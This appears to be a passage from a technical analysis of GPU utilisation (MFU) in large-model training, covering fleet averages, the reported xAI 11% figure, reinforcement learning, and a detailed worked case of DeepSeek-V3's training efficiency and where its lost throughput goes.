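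That allows a rough comparison between a tuned test and a real run. Both models are very sparse mixtures of experts, both figures use BF16, and the chips are similar. The test reached 29% utilisation and Beam 21%, so Beam would have run about 1.4 times as fast if it had matched the test. Unfinished tuning can't explain all of that difference, because some must come from Beam's cluster being 24 times as large and some from the uneven routing in real training.

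### Company fleets and the xAI memo

Developers are more likely to publicise runs that went well, but NVIDIA's internal monitoring gives an idea of ordinary training. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of the company's large clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% they describe as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads had MFU data, so the MFU of the rest was unknown.

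They also examined 608 training jobs that one research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 chips, and their average MFU was 25.1%. This average is slightly too high because the training software overcounted FLOPs for some models. The worst-affected jobs all used 288 chips, and excluding all jobs of that size lowers the average to about 23%. For an 8-billion-parameter model that mixed several kinds of layer, the software reported 24.5% when the chips' own counters showed 15.6%. After engineers corrected the formula, the software reported about 18% for runs of a similar model on 1,536 chips.

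These jobs provide little evidence about how utilisation changes with cluster size. Average utilisation was 35.0% on 1,024 chips, 12.4% on 1,536, 24.0% on 2,944 and 13.6% on 5,888. Different models ran at different sizes, and the largest group had only nine jobs.

NVIDIA's averages cover only running jobs and exclude chips that nobody was using, so even the 20% isn't the share of the whole fleet's peak that went into training. This distinction matters for the most widely quoted low figure, which comes from Elon Musk's company xAI.

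In 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that xAI's MFU had been "around 11% in recent weeks". Her source had seen the data in an internal memo, which Business Insider had reported on earlier. xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. A researcher at a rival company told her that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low.

It is unclear whether the 11% describes one large run or all of xAI's chips. Palazzolo introduces the figure by explaining that GPU use falls while researchers analyse results and decide what to do next, which would fit an average across all the chips that includes idle time. However, MFU normally describes a single run. The article also does not say whether the figure covers small experiments, reinforcement learning or serving finished models, or which number format it assumes.

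Each of these could change the meaning of the 11% figure by a factor of two. If it was measured against the FP8 peak, it is equivalent to 22% of the BF16 peak. If it is an average over a fleet that was half idle, the working half ran at 22%, about Beam's level. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, citing The New York Times, reports that xAI's Colossus data centre used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025. And if the 11% covers a run with all its interruptions, it should be compared with Beam's 14% rather than its 21%. xAI's training may well have been less efficient than usual, but the memo doesn't show by how much.

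Press reports of the 11% figure have added errors. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* treats it as the share of chips in use, or about 60,000 GPUs, but MFU can be 11% even when every chip is busy all day. The headline also attributes 43–46% "from their fleets" to Meta and Google, although neither company appears to publish a fleet-wide MFU. The Croatian outlet Bug, in *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, gives 40% as the level rival laboratories achieve, but the researcher had described it as a level most of them struggle to exceed.

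### Reinforcement learning

MFU figures almost always describe pretraining, which accounts for a shrinking share of developers' chip use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. One set of chips has to generate each attempt before another set can train on it, and for a long coding task this can involve many rounds of writing text and running tools.

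Beam's reinforcement learning took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300 chips. If Reflection kept them all in use, that is about 7.1 million chip-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million used for pretraining. For every chip that trained the model, another 3.9 to 5.4 ran it to generate attempts. So at most about a fifth of the chips were doing the kind of work that MFU was designed to measure. Reflection's MFU table covers only pretraining and midtraining, and public measurements for reinforcement learning at this scale are hard to find.

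A rough calculation suggests that utilisation is low by the usual standard. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which needs 2 FLOPs per active parameter, while training on it needs 6. If every token goes through the generating chips once and the training chips once, the training chips do three quarters of the arithmetic. They make up about a fifth of the hardware, so each does 12 to 16 times as much arithmetic as a generating chip. If the training chips matched the 21% utilisation of Beam's pretraining, the average over all the chips would be 4% to 6% of peak.

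The real figure could be higher or lower. In Beam's run, the generating chips processed many tokens more than once, because they had to reprocess the earlier part of an attempt after each update to the model. Whether this extra arithmetic counts as useful is debatable. Some attempts never reached the training chips. The training chips also lost throughput because they worked on long sequences with full recomputation and sometimes had to wait for enough attempts to be ready.

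A chip that generates text does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, so memory speed limits it long before its Tensor Cores do. The 5% figure therefore doesn't mean that software could make such a run 20 times as fast. Tokens per second on given hardware is a more sensible measure for text generation. A kernel that speeds up pretraining may affect less than a third of the chip-hours behind a model like Beam.

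### What the leading developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how efficiently they train their current models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, gives a 60% efficiency figure for Anthropic, but as an invented example, not an estimate. Even NVIDIA, which has an incentive to advertise high utilisation, reports it selectively. Pedersen and colleagues' chart of a month of training on 6,144 GB200 chips plots MFU relative to its average, so it shows how MFU varied but not its actual value.

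Any estimate of utilisation in "frontier" runs is therefore an extrapolation from open-weight developers, a chip maker's speed tests and remarks by unnamed people. It could be too low, because the leading companies can afford more performance engineers than Reflection, or too high, because they train on larger clusters and move to new chips before the software has matured. For a current pretraining run at one of these companies, anything from about 20% to 40% of the BF16 peak seems defensible. The lower figure comes from Beam and the upper one from the anonymous researcher in The Information.

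### The trend since 2019

The longest record anyone has put forward is the commenter's list, mostly written by Claude, that persuaded Byrnes that utilisation had stayed level. The list covers well-documented runs, so it leaves out any that people preferred not to document. The low end of its range, 30%, is above the average for the 608 jobs at NVIDIA.

In NVIDIA's tests, Qwen3-235B ran at 32% of peak on the H100 and 30% on the GB200, with the same number format and number of chips. The GB200's peak is 2.5 times as high, so the software had to supply it with work at nearly 2.5 times the rate to keep utilisation about the same. This matches Byrnes's Red Queen argument, but the comparison covers only one change of chip, and both results come from carefully tuned software.

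Over a longer period, the published numbers have fallen. Korthikanti and colleagues reached 54% in 2022, while the best BF16 result in the table from 2026 is 34%. Korthikanti's model was dense, meaning that every token used all of its parameters, whereas the recent ones are sparse mixtures of many small experts. According to NVIDIA, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time in training a dense model, Llama 3 405B, but less than 50% with DeepSeek-V3. If the multiplications ran equally fast in both, that difference alone would reduce 54% to 39% or less. Developers accept the loss because a sparse model needs far less arithmetic per token for the same quality.

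Two results from different years may also differ simply because they used different training software. On identical hardware, the best configuration Ding and colleagues could find in one framework was up to three times slower than the best in another. That gap is larger than any change over time in the published figures.

Utilisation has probably stayed about level for comparable models with well-tuned software, at least over the latest change of chip, and nothing in this evidence suggests a steady rise. The typical published figure is lower than in 2022, mainly because developers have moved to sparser models. Almost all the evidence for the years before 2022 comes from the commenter's list, which is too weak to support a firm view.

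## DeepSeek-V3 as a worked case

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and described its training in far more detail than most companies do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's dimensions, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours, and describes most of the engineering. These details are enough to calculate the run's utilisation, and DeepSeek's engineers later published a measured value to compare with the result.

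The run used 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. It has the same peak BF16 and FP8 throughput as the H100, but the links between chips in one machine carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

### From chip-hours to MFU

DeepSeek pretrained the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours. By the rule of six, this took 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOPs (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). The GPU-hours come to 9.59 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged 343 TFLOP/s. That is 35% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak.

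The rule of six leaves out the part of attention that involves no parameters, which is fairly large in DeepSeek-V3. Each of the model's 61 layers has 128 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel. To compare two tokens, a head multiplies two vectors of 192 numbers, then uses the result to weight a vector of 128 numbers. This takes 320 multiplications and 320 additions, or 640 FLOPs. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, each token attends to about 2,048 earlier tokens on average. The forward pass therefore takes 640 × 128 × 61 × 2,048 FLOPs per token, or about 10 billion, and the backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of about 31 billion. Counting all 4,096 tokens instead of only the earlier ones would give about 61 billion. The usual shortcut for that larger figure, 12 × layers × width × sequence length, gives only about 21 billion, because it assumes that the heads together are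 as wide as the model, and DeepSeek-V3's are much wider.

The parameter count also needs a small correction. *An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture*, from ezyang's series on the model, counts 36.6 billion active parameters, including the matrix that produces the final predictions but not the input embedding. At six FLOPs per parameter, that is about 220 billion FLOPs per token, and attention brings the total to about 250 billion.

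DeepSeek-V3 also has a small extra module that learns to predict one token further ahead, which users can discard after training. Going by the published matrix sizes, training the module takes another 10 billion FLOPs per token. This brings the total to 261 billion, which matches the count used for NVIDIA's speed tests of the same design. The table shows how the result changes with the FLOP count, using the same tokens and GPU-hours in every row.

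| FLOPs counted | FLOPs per token | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion parameters only | 222 billion | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| 36.6 billion parameters and halved attention | 250 billion | 387 | 39% | 20% |
| The same, plus the extra module | 261 billion | 402 | 41% | 20% |
| 36.6 billion parameters and full attention | 281 billion | 434 | 44% | 22% |

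*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports a measured MFU of 38.94% with the halved attention term and 43.73% with the full one, both against the BF16 peak. The engineers took the measurements to compare two ways of wiring the cluster's network, which differed in speed by about 0.1%. They also give 250 billion FLOPs per token, the same as the calculation above.

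This close agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the reported total seems to have been calculated from a typical training rate, not logged from all the time the cluster spent on the run. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours. If so, the total excludes time lost to crashes and restarts. DeepSeek mentions no serious trouble and says it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state, but it doesn't publish a goodput figure. The 39% is therefore comparable with Beam's 21% in steady running, not with the 14% that includes Beam's interruptions.

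*How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, an outside analysis by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives slightly lower figures of 37.2% from a public script and 36.2% after correcting the script's units, with an upper bound of 39.0%. Its formulas are nearly the same as those above, with attention halved, and they give 39% for the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported. The lower results probably come from errors in converting units. At one point the published code divides by 1,024 instead of 1,000, and a net error of two such factors would turn 39.0% into 37.2%.

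### Why neither peak is the right ceiling

DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, so the BF16 peak is too low an upper limit for the run's speed, and a run like this could in principle exceed it. But DeepSeek used BF16 or higher precision for the core of attention, the output matrix, the small matrices used to choose experts, the embedding and the normalisation steps, because rounding errors did more harm there. No software could bring such a run to the FP8 peak without changing how DeepSeek chose to train the model.

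The published dimensions make it possible to estimate the split. Of the 250 billion FLOPs per token, attention takes 31 billion, the output matrix 5.6 billion and the expert-choosing matrices less than 1 billion. If everything else ran in FP8, the FP8 share was about 85%. The blended ceiling is the weighted harmonic mean of the two peaks:

1 / (0.85 / 1,978 + 0.15 / 989) ≈ 1,720 TFLOP/s

DeepSeek's measured 385 TFLOP/s is 22% of this ceiling. A perfect run with the same mix of formats would have an MFU of 174% against the BF16 peak. The result isn't very sensitive to the assumed share of operations in FP8. With a 70% share, the ceiling would be about 1,520 TFLOP/s and utilisation 25%.

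Even 1,720 is generous, because this generation of chips also spends time converting numbers to FP8 and handling the scaling factors that keep them in range. *Memory*, another post in ezyang's series, counts an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation but calls this optimistic.

The H100 that Pedersen and colleagues tested held only 74% of its top clock speed under continuous load. If the H800 behaves the same way, the ceiling falls to about 1,270 TFLOP/s, and DeepSeek reached 30% of it. This estimate probably overstates the effect, since a chip that often waits for data draws less power and can keep a higher clock speed.

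### What the engineers did by hand

Communication between chips could have slowed the run more than anything else. Each layer with experts has 256 of them to choose from, spread over 64 chips in eight machines, and the model picks eight for each token. The token's activations have to travel to the chips that hold those experts and back. DeepSeek put the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so a simple implementation would have left the Tensor Cores idle for about half the time. NVIDIA similarly warns that, without optimisation, this traffic can take up to 60% of total training time in models of this design.

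DeepSeek's main answer to the communication delay was DualPipe, a schedule for pipeline parallelism that overlaps communication with computation. It pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another on the same chip, so the chip can compute for one while the other's data is travelling. The engineers divided each pass into four steps: computing attention, sending tokens to their experts, running the experts, and collecting the results. They adjusted by hand how to divide the chip between communication and computation.

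DualPipe also shortens the pipeline bubble. It feeds small batches into the pipeline from both ends at once, so the groups of chips at each end wait less for work. Like earlier "zero bubble" schedules, it also has chips calculate weight gradients when they would otherwise be waiting. This is possible because other chips need the gradient of a layer's input as soon as possible, but the gradient of its weights isn't needed until the step ends. DeepSeek gives formulas for the idle time under three schedules. In these formulas, p is the number of pipeline stages, F the time for one forward pass through a stage, B the time for a full backward pass, W the part of B spent on weight gradients, and P the time for an overlapped forward-backward pair.

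| Schedule | Idle time per step |
|---|---|
| 1F1B, an older standard schedule | (p − 1)(F + B) |
| ZB1P, a zero-bubble schedule | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(P + B − 3W) |

DeepSeek used 16 pipeline stages. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation and one of communication, and a backward pass takes the same for the input gradient plus one unit of computation for the weight gradient, then F is 2, B is 3 and W is 1. If an overlapped pair hides all its communication, P is 3. The older schedule would waste 75 units of time per step, the zero-bubble schedule 45 and DualPipe 21. The timings are invented, but they follow the 1:1 ratio of computation to communication that DeepSeek reported. DualPipe also requires each chip to store parameters for two parts of the model and slightly more activations.

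Communication uses processing capacity even when it overlaps with computation, because on the H800 the processing blocks that do arithmetic also have to manage the traffic. DeepSeek wrote its own communication kernels to reduce this use. They send a token to another machine over the slower network, at 50 gigabytes per second, then forward it to the right chip over the faster links inside that machine, at about 160. The engineers ran both transfers at the same time and went below NVIDIA's usual programming language to its low-level instruction set, partly so that the communication kernels would interfere less with other kernels. The communication kernels kept both networks fully busy using 20 of the chip's 132 processing blocks, leaving 112 for computation.

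DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. A token's eight experts could sit on eight different machines, which would mean sending it over the slow network eight times. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, which cuts this traffic by up to half. An automated optimiser that only rewrites kernels could not have found this saving, because the restriction changes which experts the model may use. Nor could it have found DeepSeek's method of balancing the load. After every step, the training software made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely, so that chips with popular experts didn't hold up the others.

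DeepSeek used FP8 to speed up the arithmetic itself, which also halved the amount of data that chips had to send when passing tokens to experts. Accuracy is harder to maintain in FP8 because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range. Software has to rescale values before multiplying them, and if a large matrix shares one scale, a single extreme value can push the others so close to zero that they lose precision. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for every 128 activations and for every 128 × 128 block of weights. The H800's Tensor Cores can't apply such scales, and they add up FP8 products with only about 14 bits of precision. In DeepSeek's test on matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096, this low precision led to errors of nearly 2%.

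The engineers worked around this by moving the partial sums after every 128 products to the chip's general-purpose cores, which applied the scales and added at 32 bits. While one group of threads did this, another could keep the Tensor Cores busy. DeepSeek compared the method with BF16 on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and found that the loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. Its technical report doesn't give the speedup, but NVIDIA's 22% gain from the same switch on GB200 chips suggests that it fell well short of the theoretical doubling.

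Memory limited many of these choices. *Memory* works through how to fit the training on chips with 80 gigabytes each, starting from a naive layout that would need more than 100 times as much. Splitting the experts over 64 chips and the layers over the pipeline makes the parameters fit comfortably, but not the activations. DeepSeek therefore stored some activations in 8 bits and one set in a 12-bit format it invented. It discarded others and recomputed them, choosing operations that take little compute to repeat. The repeated matrix multiplications amount to 6.7 billion FLOPs per token, or less than 3% of the total, compared with about a third for full recomputation. The memory savings let DeepSeek do without tensor parallelism, which would have been slow over the H800's reduced links.

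### Twenty seconds of training

In each training step at full batch size, the cluster processed 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens. Zhao and colleagues measured how long each part of a step took:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped forward and backward passes | 13.95 | 70% |
| Forward passes alone | 1.13 | 6% |
| Backward passes alone, input gradients | 1.99 | 10% |
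| Backward passes alone, weight gradients | 0.48 | 2% |
| Pipeline bubble | 2.06 | 10% |
| Optimiser | 0.29 | 1% |
| Whole step | 19.93 | 100% |

The paper labels the first row only "1F1B", which presumably means the long middle stretch in which DualPipe pairs forward and backward passes.

Removing the bubble entirely would cut the step to 17.87 seconds, make training 11.5% faster and raise MFU from 38.9% to 43.4%. That would save about six days on a 54-day run, but close only a small part of the gap to the ceiling. It may also be hard to achieve. According to *Memory*, zero-bubble schedules trade idle time against activation memory, so an engineer can usually shorten the bubble only by storing more activations. The post's own layout, which uses a later version of DualPipe, leaves about 18 gigabytes free on each chip, and temporary buffers need part of that.

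The bubble probably took up a larger share of each step early in the run, because DeepSeek started with smaller batches and the bubble under DualPipe doesn't shrink when a step has less work. The batch size started at 3,072 sequences and increased gradually, but only over the first 469 billion tokens, about 3% of the total.

Most of the shortfall therefore arises while the chips have work to do. Each chip handled 30,720 tokens per step. At the rated speed for each number format, the arithmetic for these tokens, including the extra prediction module and the recomputation, would take about 4.8 seconds. If the clock ran at 74% of its maximum, it would take 6.5 seconds. With 20 processing blocks also busy moving data, it would take 7.7 seconds. The bubble and the optimiser add 2.4 seconds, bringing the total to about 10 seconds of the 20-second step.

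The other 10 seconds must go to kernels that run slower than their chips allow, to steps that involve little arithmetic, and to any communication that DualPipe failed to hide. NVIDIA reports that in its own software, choosing experts and rearranging the tokens for them adds about 9% to the time a layer takes, even after optimisation. Converting numbers to FP8 may also take some of the time. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how the chip reads activations from memory, converts them, writes them back and then reads them again to multiply them. No public breakdown shows how the 10 seconds divide among these causes.

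If software could eliminate all 10 seconds and the bubble, with the clock speed and communication method unchanged, the run would go about 2.5 times as fast. This upper limit is unrealistic because all the small steps between matrix multiplications would have to take no time.

### Later runs of the same model

The natural test of how much computing power DeepSeek left unused is whether anyone has since trained the same model faster on similar chips. The best measure of speed is tokens per second per chip, because it doesn't depend on how people count FLOPs. DeepSeek's run processed about 1,540 tokens per second on each chip.

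NVIDIA's 2026 tests on 1,024 H100s reached 368 TFLOP/s, or about 1,410 tokens per second, per chip, which is 9% slower than DeepSeek. NVIDIA had the advantage of more than a year of further development, chips with the full 900-gigabyte links, half as many chips to coordinate, and an artificially even spread of tokens among experts. Its software could also use DeepEP, the communication library that DeepSeek had released to the public. But NVIDIA was testing a general-purpose training library that has to work for many models, whereas DeepSeek wrote its software for its own cluster. NVIDIA may also have put more effort into its newer chips.

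The model runs much faster on those newer chips. NVIDIA reached 1,048 TFLOP/s on the GB200, or about 4,000 tokens per second, which is 2.6 times DeepSeek's speed. On the GB300 it reached 1,233 TFLOP/s, or about 4,700 tokens per second, which is 3.1 times DeepSeek's speed. But almost all of the GB200's gain comes from the chip, because its BF16 peak is 2.5 times the H800's. By the same count of FLOPs, DeepSeek reached 41% of the H800's BF16 peak and NVIDIA reached 42% of the GB200's.

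The cloud company CoreWeave announced that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 in two minutes on 8,192 GB300 chips. The result was for MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and which first included DeepSeek-V3 in version 6.0. The run was much shorter than full training. If each chip processed 4,700 tokens per second, as in NVIDIA's tests, the cluster would have processed fewer than 5 billion tokens in two minutes, about one three-thousandth of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion. At that rate, training on the full amount would take more than four days.

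MLPerf's results also don't show how much software could recover on older hardware, because they measure time to a quality target on new chips. Wccftech credits the GB300's lead over the GB200 partly to a 4-bit number format, and NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* puts that lead at up to 1.6 times at the same scale. The results do show that larger clusters are harder to keep busy. In Wccftech's list, 4,096 GB300s took 3.09 minutes and 8,192 took 2.02, so twice as many chips finished only 1.5 times as fast. Some of that loss may come from extra training rather than idle chips, because larger clusters often use larger batches, which can need more tokens to reach the same quality.

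### Two readings of a low figure

People draw opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's utilisation, which was only 22% of the blended ceiling. If even a team this skilled fell so far short, an automated optimiser might find a great deal to recover. Or the remaining losses might be very hard to remove, since this team had already tried.

The H800's slow links don't seem to explain the low figure. If they did, developers with unrestricted chips should do much better, and this run would be a poor guide to theirs. But in NVIDIA's test, H100s trained the model slightly more slowly, even though their links are more than twice as fast. DeepSeek's engineers put a great deal of effort into working around the slow links, and seem to have lost little speed to them in the end.

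DeepSeek's own record is the strongest evidence that more of V3's lost computing power was recoverable. Baobao Algorithm Notes estimates that DeepSeek's previous model, V2, trained at about 21% of the BF16 peak, and V3's figure is nearly twice as high. Part of the improvement came from switching to FP8, which raises any MFU measured against the BF16 peak, and V3 is also a different model. Still, a team that had stopped at V2 could have made the same argument, wrongly, that its remaining losses were too hard to recover.

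DeepSeek could also reasonably have stopped tuning on economic grounds while gains were still available. At the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, pretraining cost $5.3 million, so making the run another 1% faster would have saved about $53,000, which might pay for a few months of one engineer's time. Cheaper automated tuning could have gone further, and fitting the model into memory looks like a good place to start. *Memory* points out that an engineer can simulate the memory use of any chip in a large cluster on a single GPU, and calls this "a good candidate for agentic hill-climbing".

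DeepSeek had constraints besides money. Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000 chips, on a network designed for up to 16,384. A developer that can't buy more chips has an unusually strong reason to find any easy efficiency gains on the ones it has, and it can reuse good training software for its next model.

The engineers' later requests also suggest that much of the rest depends on hardware. They wanted separate circuits for communication, to free the processing blocks for arithmetic. They also wanted Tensor Cores that apply fine-grained scales themselves and add FP8 products more precisely, and a way to convert numbers to FP8 as they are transferred from memory. NVIDIA's next generation of chips does support fine-grained scaling. But the engineers were writing for chip designers, so they naturally focused on hardware, and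 at least one of the problems they raised can be partly solved in software. When running the finished model for users, DeepSeek already handles communication between experts without using any processing blocks. It had not done the same for training, where the blocks also have to add up the experts' results.

Removing all the losses that the published figures identify would make training about 1.35 times as fast, by a rough estimate. This assumes that an optimiser could remove the whole bubble, free all 20 processing blocks and avoid all recomputation of matrix multiplications, and that the working part of the step would speed up in full proportion. The estimate is optimistic, because much of the working time depends on memory speed and wouldn't benefit from more processing blocks. Any further gain would have to come from the unexplained 10 seconds, through faster kernels across the whole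 model. Halving those 10 seconds alone would also make the run about a third faster. NVIDIA's slower result on the H100 suggests that specialists had not found an easy way to do that by early 2026, at least not in software meant for general use.

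## Where the throughput goes and how much software could recover

About half of each 20-second step in DeepSeek's run went to losses that no public source breaks down. Measurements on other systems show that such losses usually come partly from the chip itself, where software can do little, and partly from how the software arranges computation, memory access and communication. Better software can shrink the second kind considerably.

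### How fast chips really multiply matrices

Even a program that only multiplies large matrices falls short of a chip's rated peak. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) timed such multiplications on single chips from two American supercomputers. An NVIDIA A100 on one reached 90% of its peak, while one die of an AMD MI250X on the other, Frontier, reached only 65%. Each MI250X has two dies, which software treats as separate devices.

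Newer chips also fall well short of their peak rates. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper about filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, uses 794.5 of 989 TFLOP/s as the achievable rate for an H100, a figure from an open engineering handbook. *AMD GPUs go brrr* (Hu, Wadsworth and Arora), which describes a Stanford project on kernels for AMD chips, gives the best rates found on two recent models.

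| Chip | Best measured BF16 rate (TFLOP/s) | Rated peak (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 280 | 312 | 90% | Singh and colleagues |
| NVIDIA H100 | 794.5 | 989 | 80% | O'Brien and colleagues, from a handbook |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 813 | 989 | 82% | Singh and colleagues, from NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,570 | 2,200 | 71% | Hu and colleagues |
| AMD MI250X, one die | 125 | 191.5 | 65% | Singh and colleagues |
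| AMD MI355X | 1,605 | 2,500 | 64% | Hu and colleagues |

Power is a large part of the explanation, as the H100's slower clock under load showed. It also affects the rated peak. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the BF16 peak of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation is 1,750 TFLOP/s for the air-cooled B100, 2,250 for the B200, which draws more power, and 2,500 for the liquid-cooled GB200.

A chip's achievable rate depends on software efficiency as well as clock frequency, according to *Posts by Ben Sander*, a series on AMD's engineering blog. A better matrix kernel could therefore raise some of the measured percentages in the table, most likely those for AMD's chips.

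A real model also needs multiplications of less convenient shapes, and a library may run some of them slowly. When Singh and colleagues trained a 320-billion-parameter model on Frontier, one type of multiplication ran at 6% of peak while the others reached 55%, because AMD's library had a poor kernel for that type's arrangement of rows and columns. The team's software then timed three arrangements of every multiplication during the first batch and kept the fastest, which cut the computing time per batch from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. The same tuning saved only 2–4% on several smaller models, so losses this large are probably rare.

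O'Brien and colleagues' results show how much the estimated speedup depends on the choice of ceiling. Their H100s averaged 558 TFLOP/s, which is 56% of the rated peak but 70% of the achievable rate. The chips could run 1.8 times as fast if they reached the rated peak, but only 1.4 times as fast if they reached the achievable rate. The run trained a dense model with 6.9 billion parameters on just 128 chips, so it avoided most of the difficulties of a large cluster.

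The 56% is probably HFU, although the paper calls it MFU. Training on 550 billion tokens took about 15,632 GPU-hours, which implies about 420 TFLOP/s of necessary arithmetic per chip, or an MFU of 42%. The team's settings include activation checkpointing, another name for recomputation. Adding a repeated forward pass brings the total to 560 TFLOP/s, which matches the reported 56% almost exactly. The chips were fairly busy, but about a quarter of their arithmetic was recomputation.

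### Operations that wait for memory

A chip can only compute on numbers that have arrived from memory. The roofline model therefore caps an operation's speed at either the chip's peak throughput or its memory bandwidth times the FLOPs the operation does per byte moved, whichever is lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* puts the H100's memory bandwidth at about 3.3 terabytes per second. Dividing the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s by that bandwidth gives about 300 FLOPs per byte, and an operation that does fewer can't reach the peak.

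Reading two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in BF16 and writing a result of the same size moves 101 megabytes, which takes 31 microseconds. Multiplying the matrices needs 137 billion FLOPs, or 139 microseconds at the chip's peak rate, so arithmetic limits the speed. Adding them needs only 17 million FLOPs, or 0.02 microseconds, but the chip still spends 31 microseconds moving data, so it runs at less than 0.1% of its peak. If a program did one such addition after every multiplication, the additions would take 18% of its time while contributing about 0.01% of the arithmetic.

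Programmers can't make that addition much faster on its own, but they can fuse it with the multiplication. Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency*, a white paper from the cloud company Lambda, profiled an 8-billion-parameter model before and after such changes. Additions and similar operations fell from 15% to 1.5% of the training step, while matrix multiplication's share rose from 56% to 69%. The second profile also used a batch three times as large, so not all of the change comes from fusion.

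Memory can also limit matrix multiplication when few tokens share the same weights. If 64 tokens pass through a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the chip does only about 62 FLOPs per byte, and the roofline caps it at 21% of peak. With 256 tokens, the cap is 76%. Mixtures of experts are hard to run efficiently because each expert receives only a small fraction of the tokens. *xAI and 10X Training* (Costello, 2026), written for the training software company Ceramic, also puts the threshold at about 256 tokens per expert.

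A larger batch gives each expert more tokens, which raises MFU, but Costello warns that it can waste computing power. Beyond a certain batch size, extra text barely improves each update to the model, and the developer gets fewer updates from the same amount of text. AMD describes a similar trade-off, in which larger batches improve utilisation but smaller ones help the model generalise. Costello's proposed software alternative is to spread the experts over 72 chips with fast links between them and pool those chips' tokens, which in his example raises the number of tokens per expert from 4 to 288.

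### Recomputation and communication

Recomputation is avoidable if the chips have enough memory. In one of Lambda's tests, 16 B200s trained Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model, at an MFU of 24% with the default settings of TorchTitan, an open-source training framework. Those settings, which dated from the A100, split every matrix across eight chips and recomputed nearly all activations. Because the B200s had more memory, Lowman and colleagues stopped splitting the matrices and recomputed only some operations. Together with their other optimisations, these changes raised MFU to 50%.

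Developers can often reduce communication delays by transferring data while the chips compute. Singh and colleagues did this on 8,192 of Frontier's dies by starting transfers early, and cut the time per batch by about a fifth. Choosing a better division of the model among chips also improved performance, by 13–45% over a standard layout at several scales. Neither change altered the model or the hardware.

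The benefit shrinks on very large clusters. Singh and colleagues' software reached 36% of peak on 8,192 dies but only 22% on 32,768, which they attribute to growing communication overhead. Their figures seem to include recomputed operations, so the MFU would be lower still. On H100s, throughput fell from 31% of peak with 1,024 chips to 23% with 6,144. All these runs lasted only ten batches, so more tuning might have helped, but the team had prepared for this scale and was competing for a supercomputing prize.

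Ding and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate faster networks. Doubling the bandwidth between machines shortened training steps by up to 29% for small jobs, but by less than 4% for two larger jobs on 128 and 256 GPUs, where computation took most of the time. So faster links would do little for a well-balanced job of moderate size, though the simulation doesn't show whether this holds for clusters with thousands of chips.

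Hiding more communication behind computation doesn't always speed up training. For a small mixture-of-experts model, Ding and colleagues found that the settings with the most overlap between the two had slower steps because they also created far more traffic. The best settings also depend on the software. When the team applied a slower framework's best settings to a faster framework on 16 A100s, the faster framework's step time rose from 0.44 to 1.3 seconds.

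### Chips that wait for each other

The pipeline bubble took up 10% of DeepSeek's training step, even with an elaborate schedule. In a simple schedule with p pipeline stages and m small batches per step, the idle share is (p − 1) / (m + p − 1). With 16 stages and 45 small batches, a quarter of the time is idle. Tripling the number of small batches reduces that to 10%, but it also triples the overall batch if their size stays the same, so Costello's objection applies again.

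Uneven expert load has a similar effect. If the busiest chip gets 20% more tokens than average, a chip with an average load spends a sixth of the expert layers' running time waiting for it. Software can improve the placement of popular experts, but it can't predict exactly where tokens will go, and forcing tokens to spread evenly may harm the model.

A slow chip delays all the others, because they have to combine their gradients before the next step. If each chip runs slowly 0.1% of the time, at least one will be slow 63% of the time in a cluster of 1,000, and almost always in a cluster of 6,144. NVIDIA routinely sees its partners' clusters train 8–12% more slowly than its own reference design with the same chips, model and batch size. Better monitoring and configuration can presumably recover much of that loss, but a kernel optimiser would not find it. Some variation is beyond a training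 team's control. The speeds Singh and colleagues measured varied noticeably from run to run even when they had reserved a whole supercomputer, probably because of network congestion or a slow file system.

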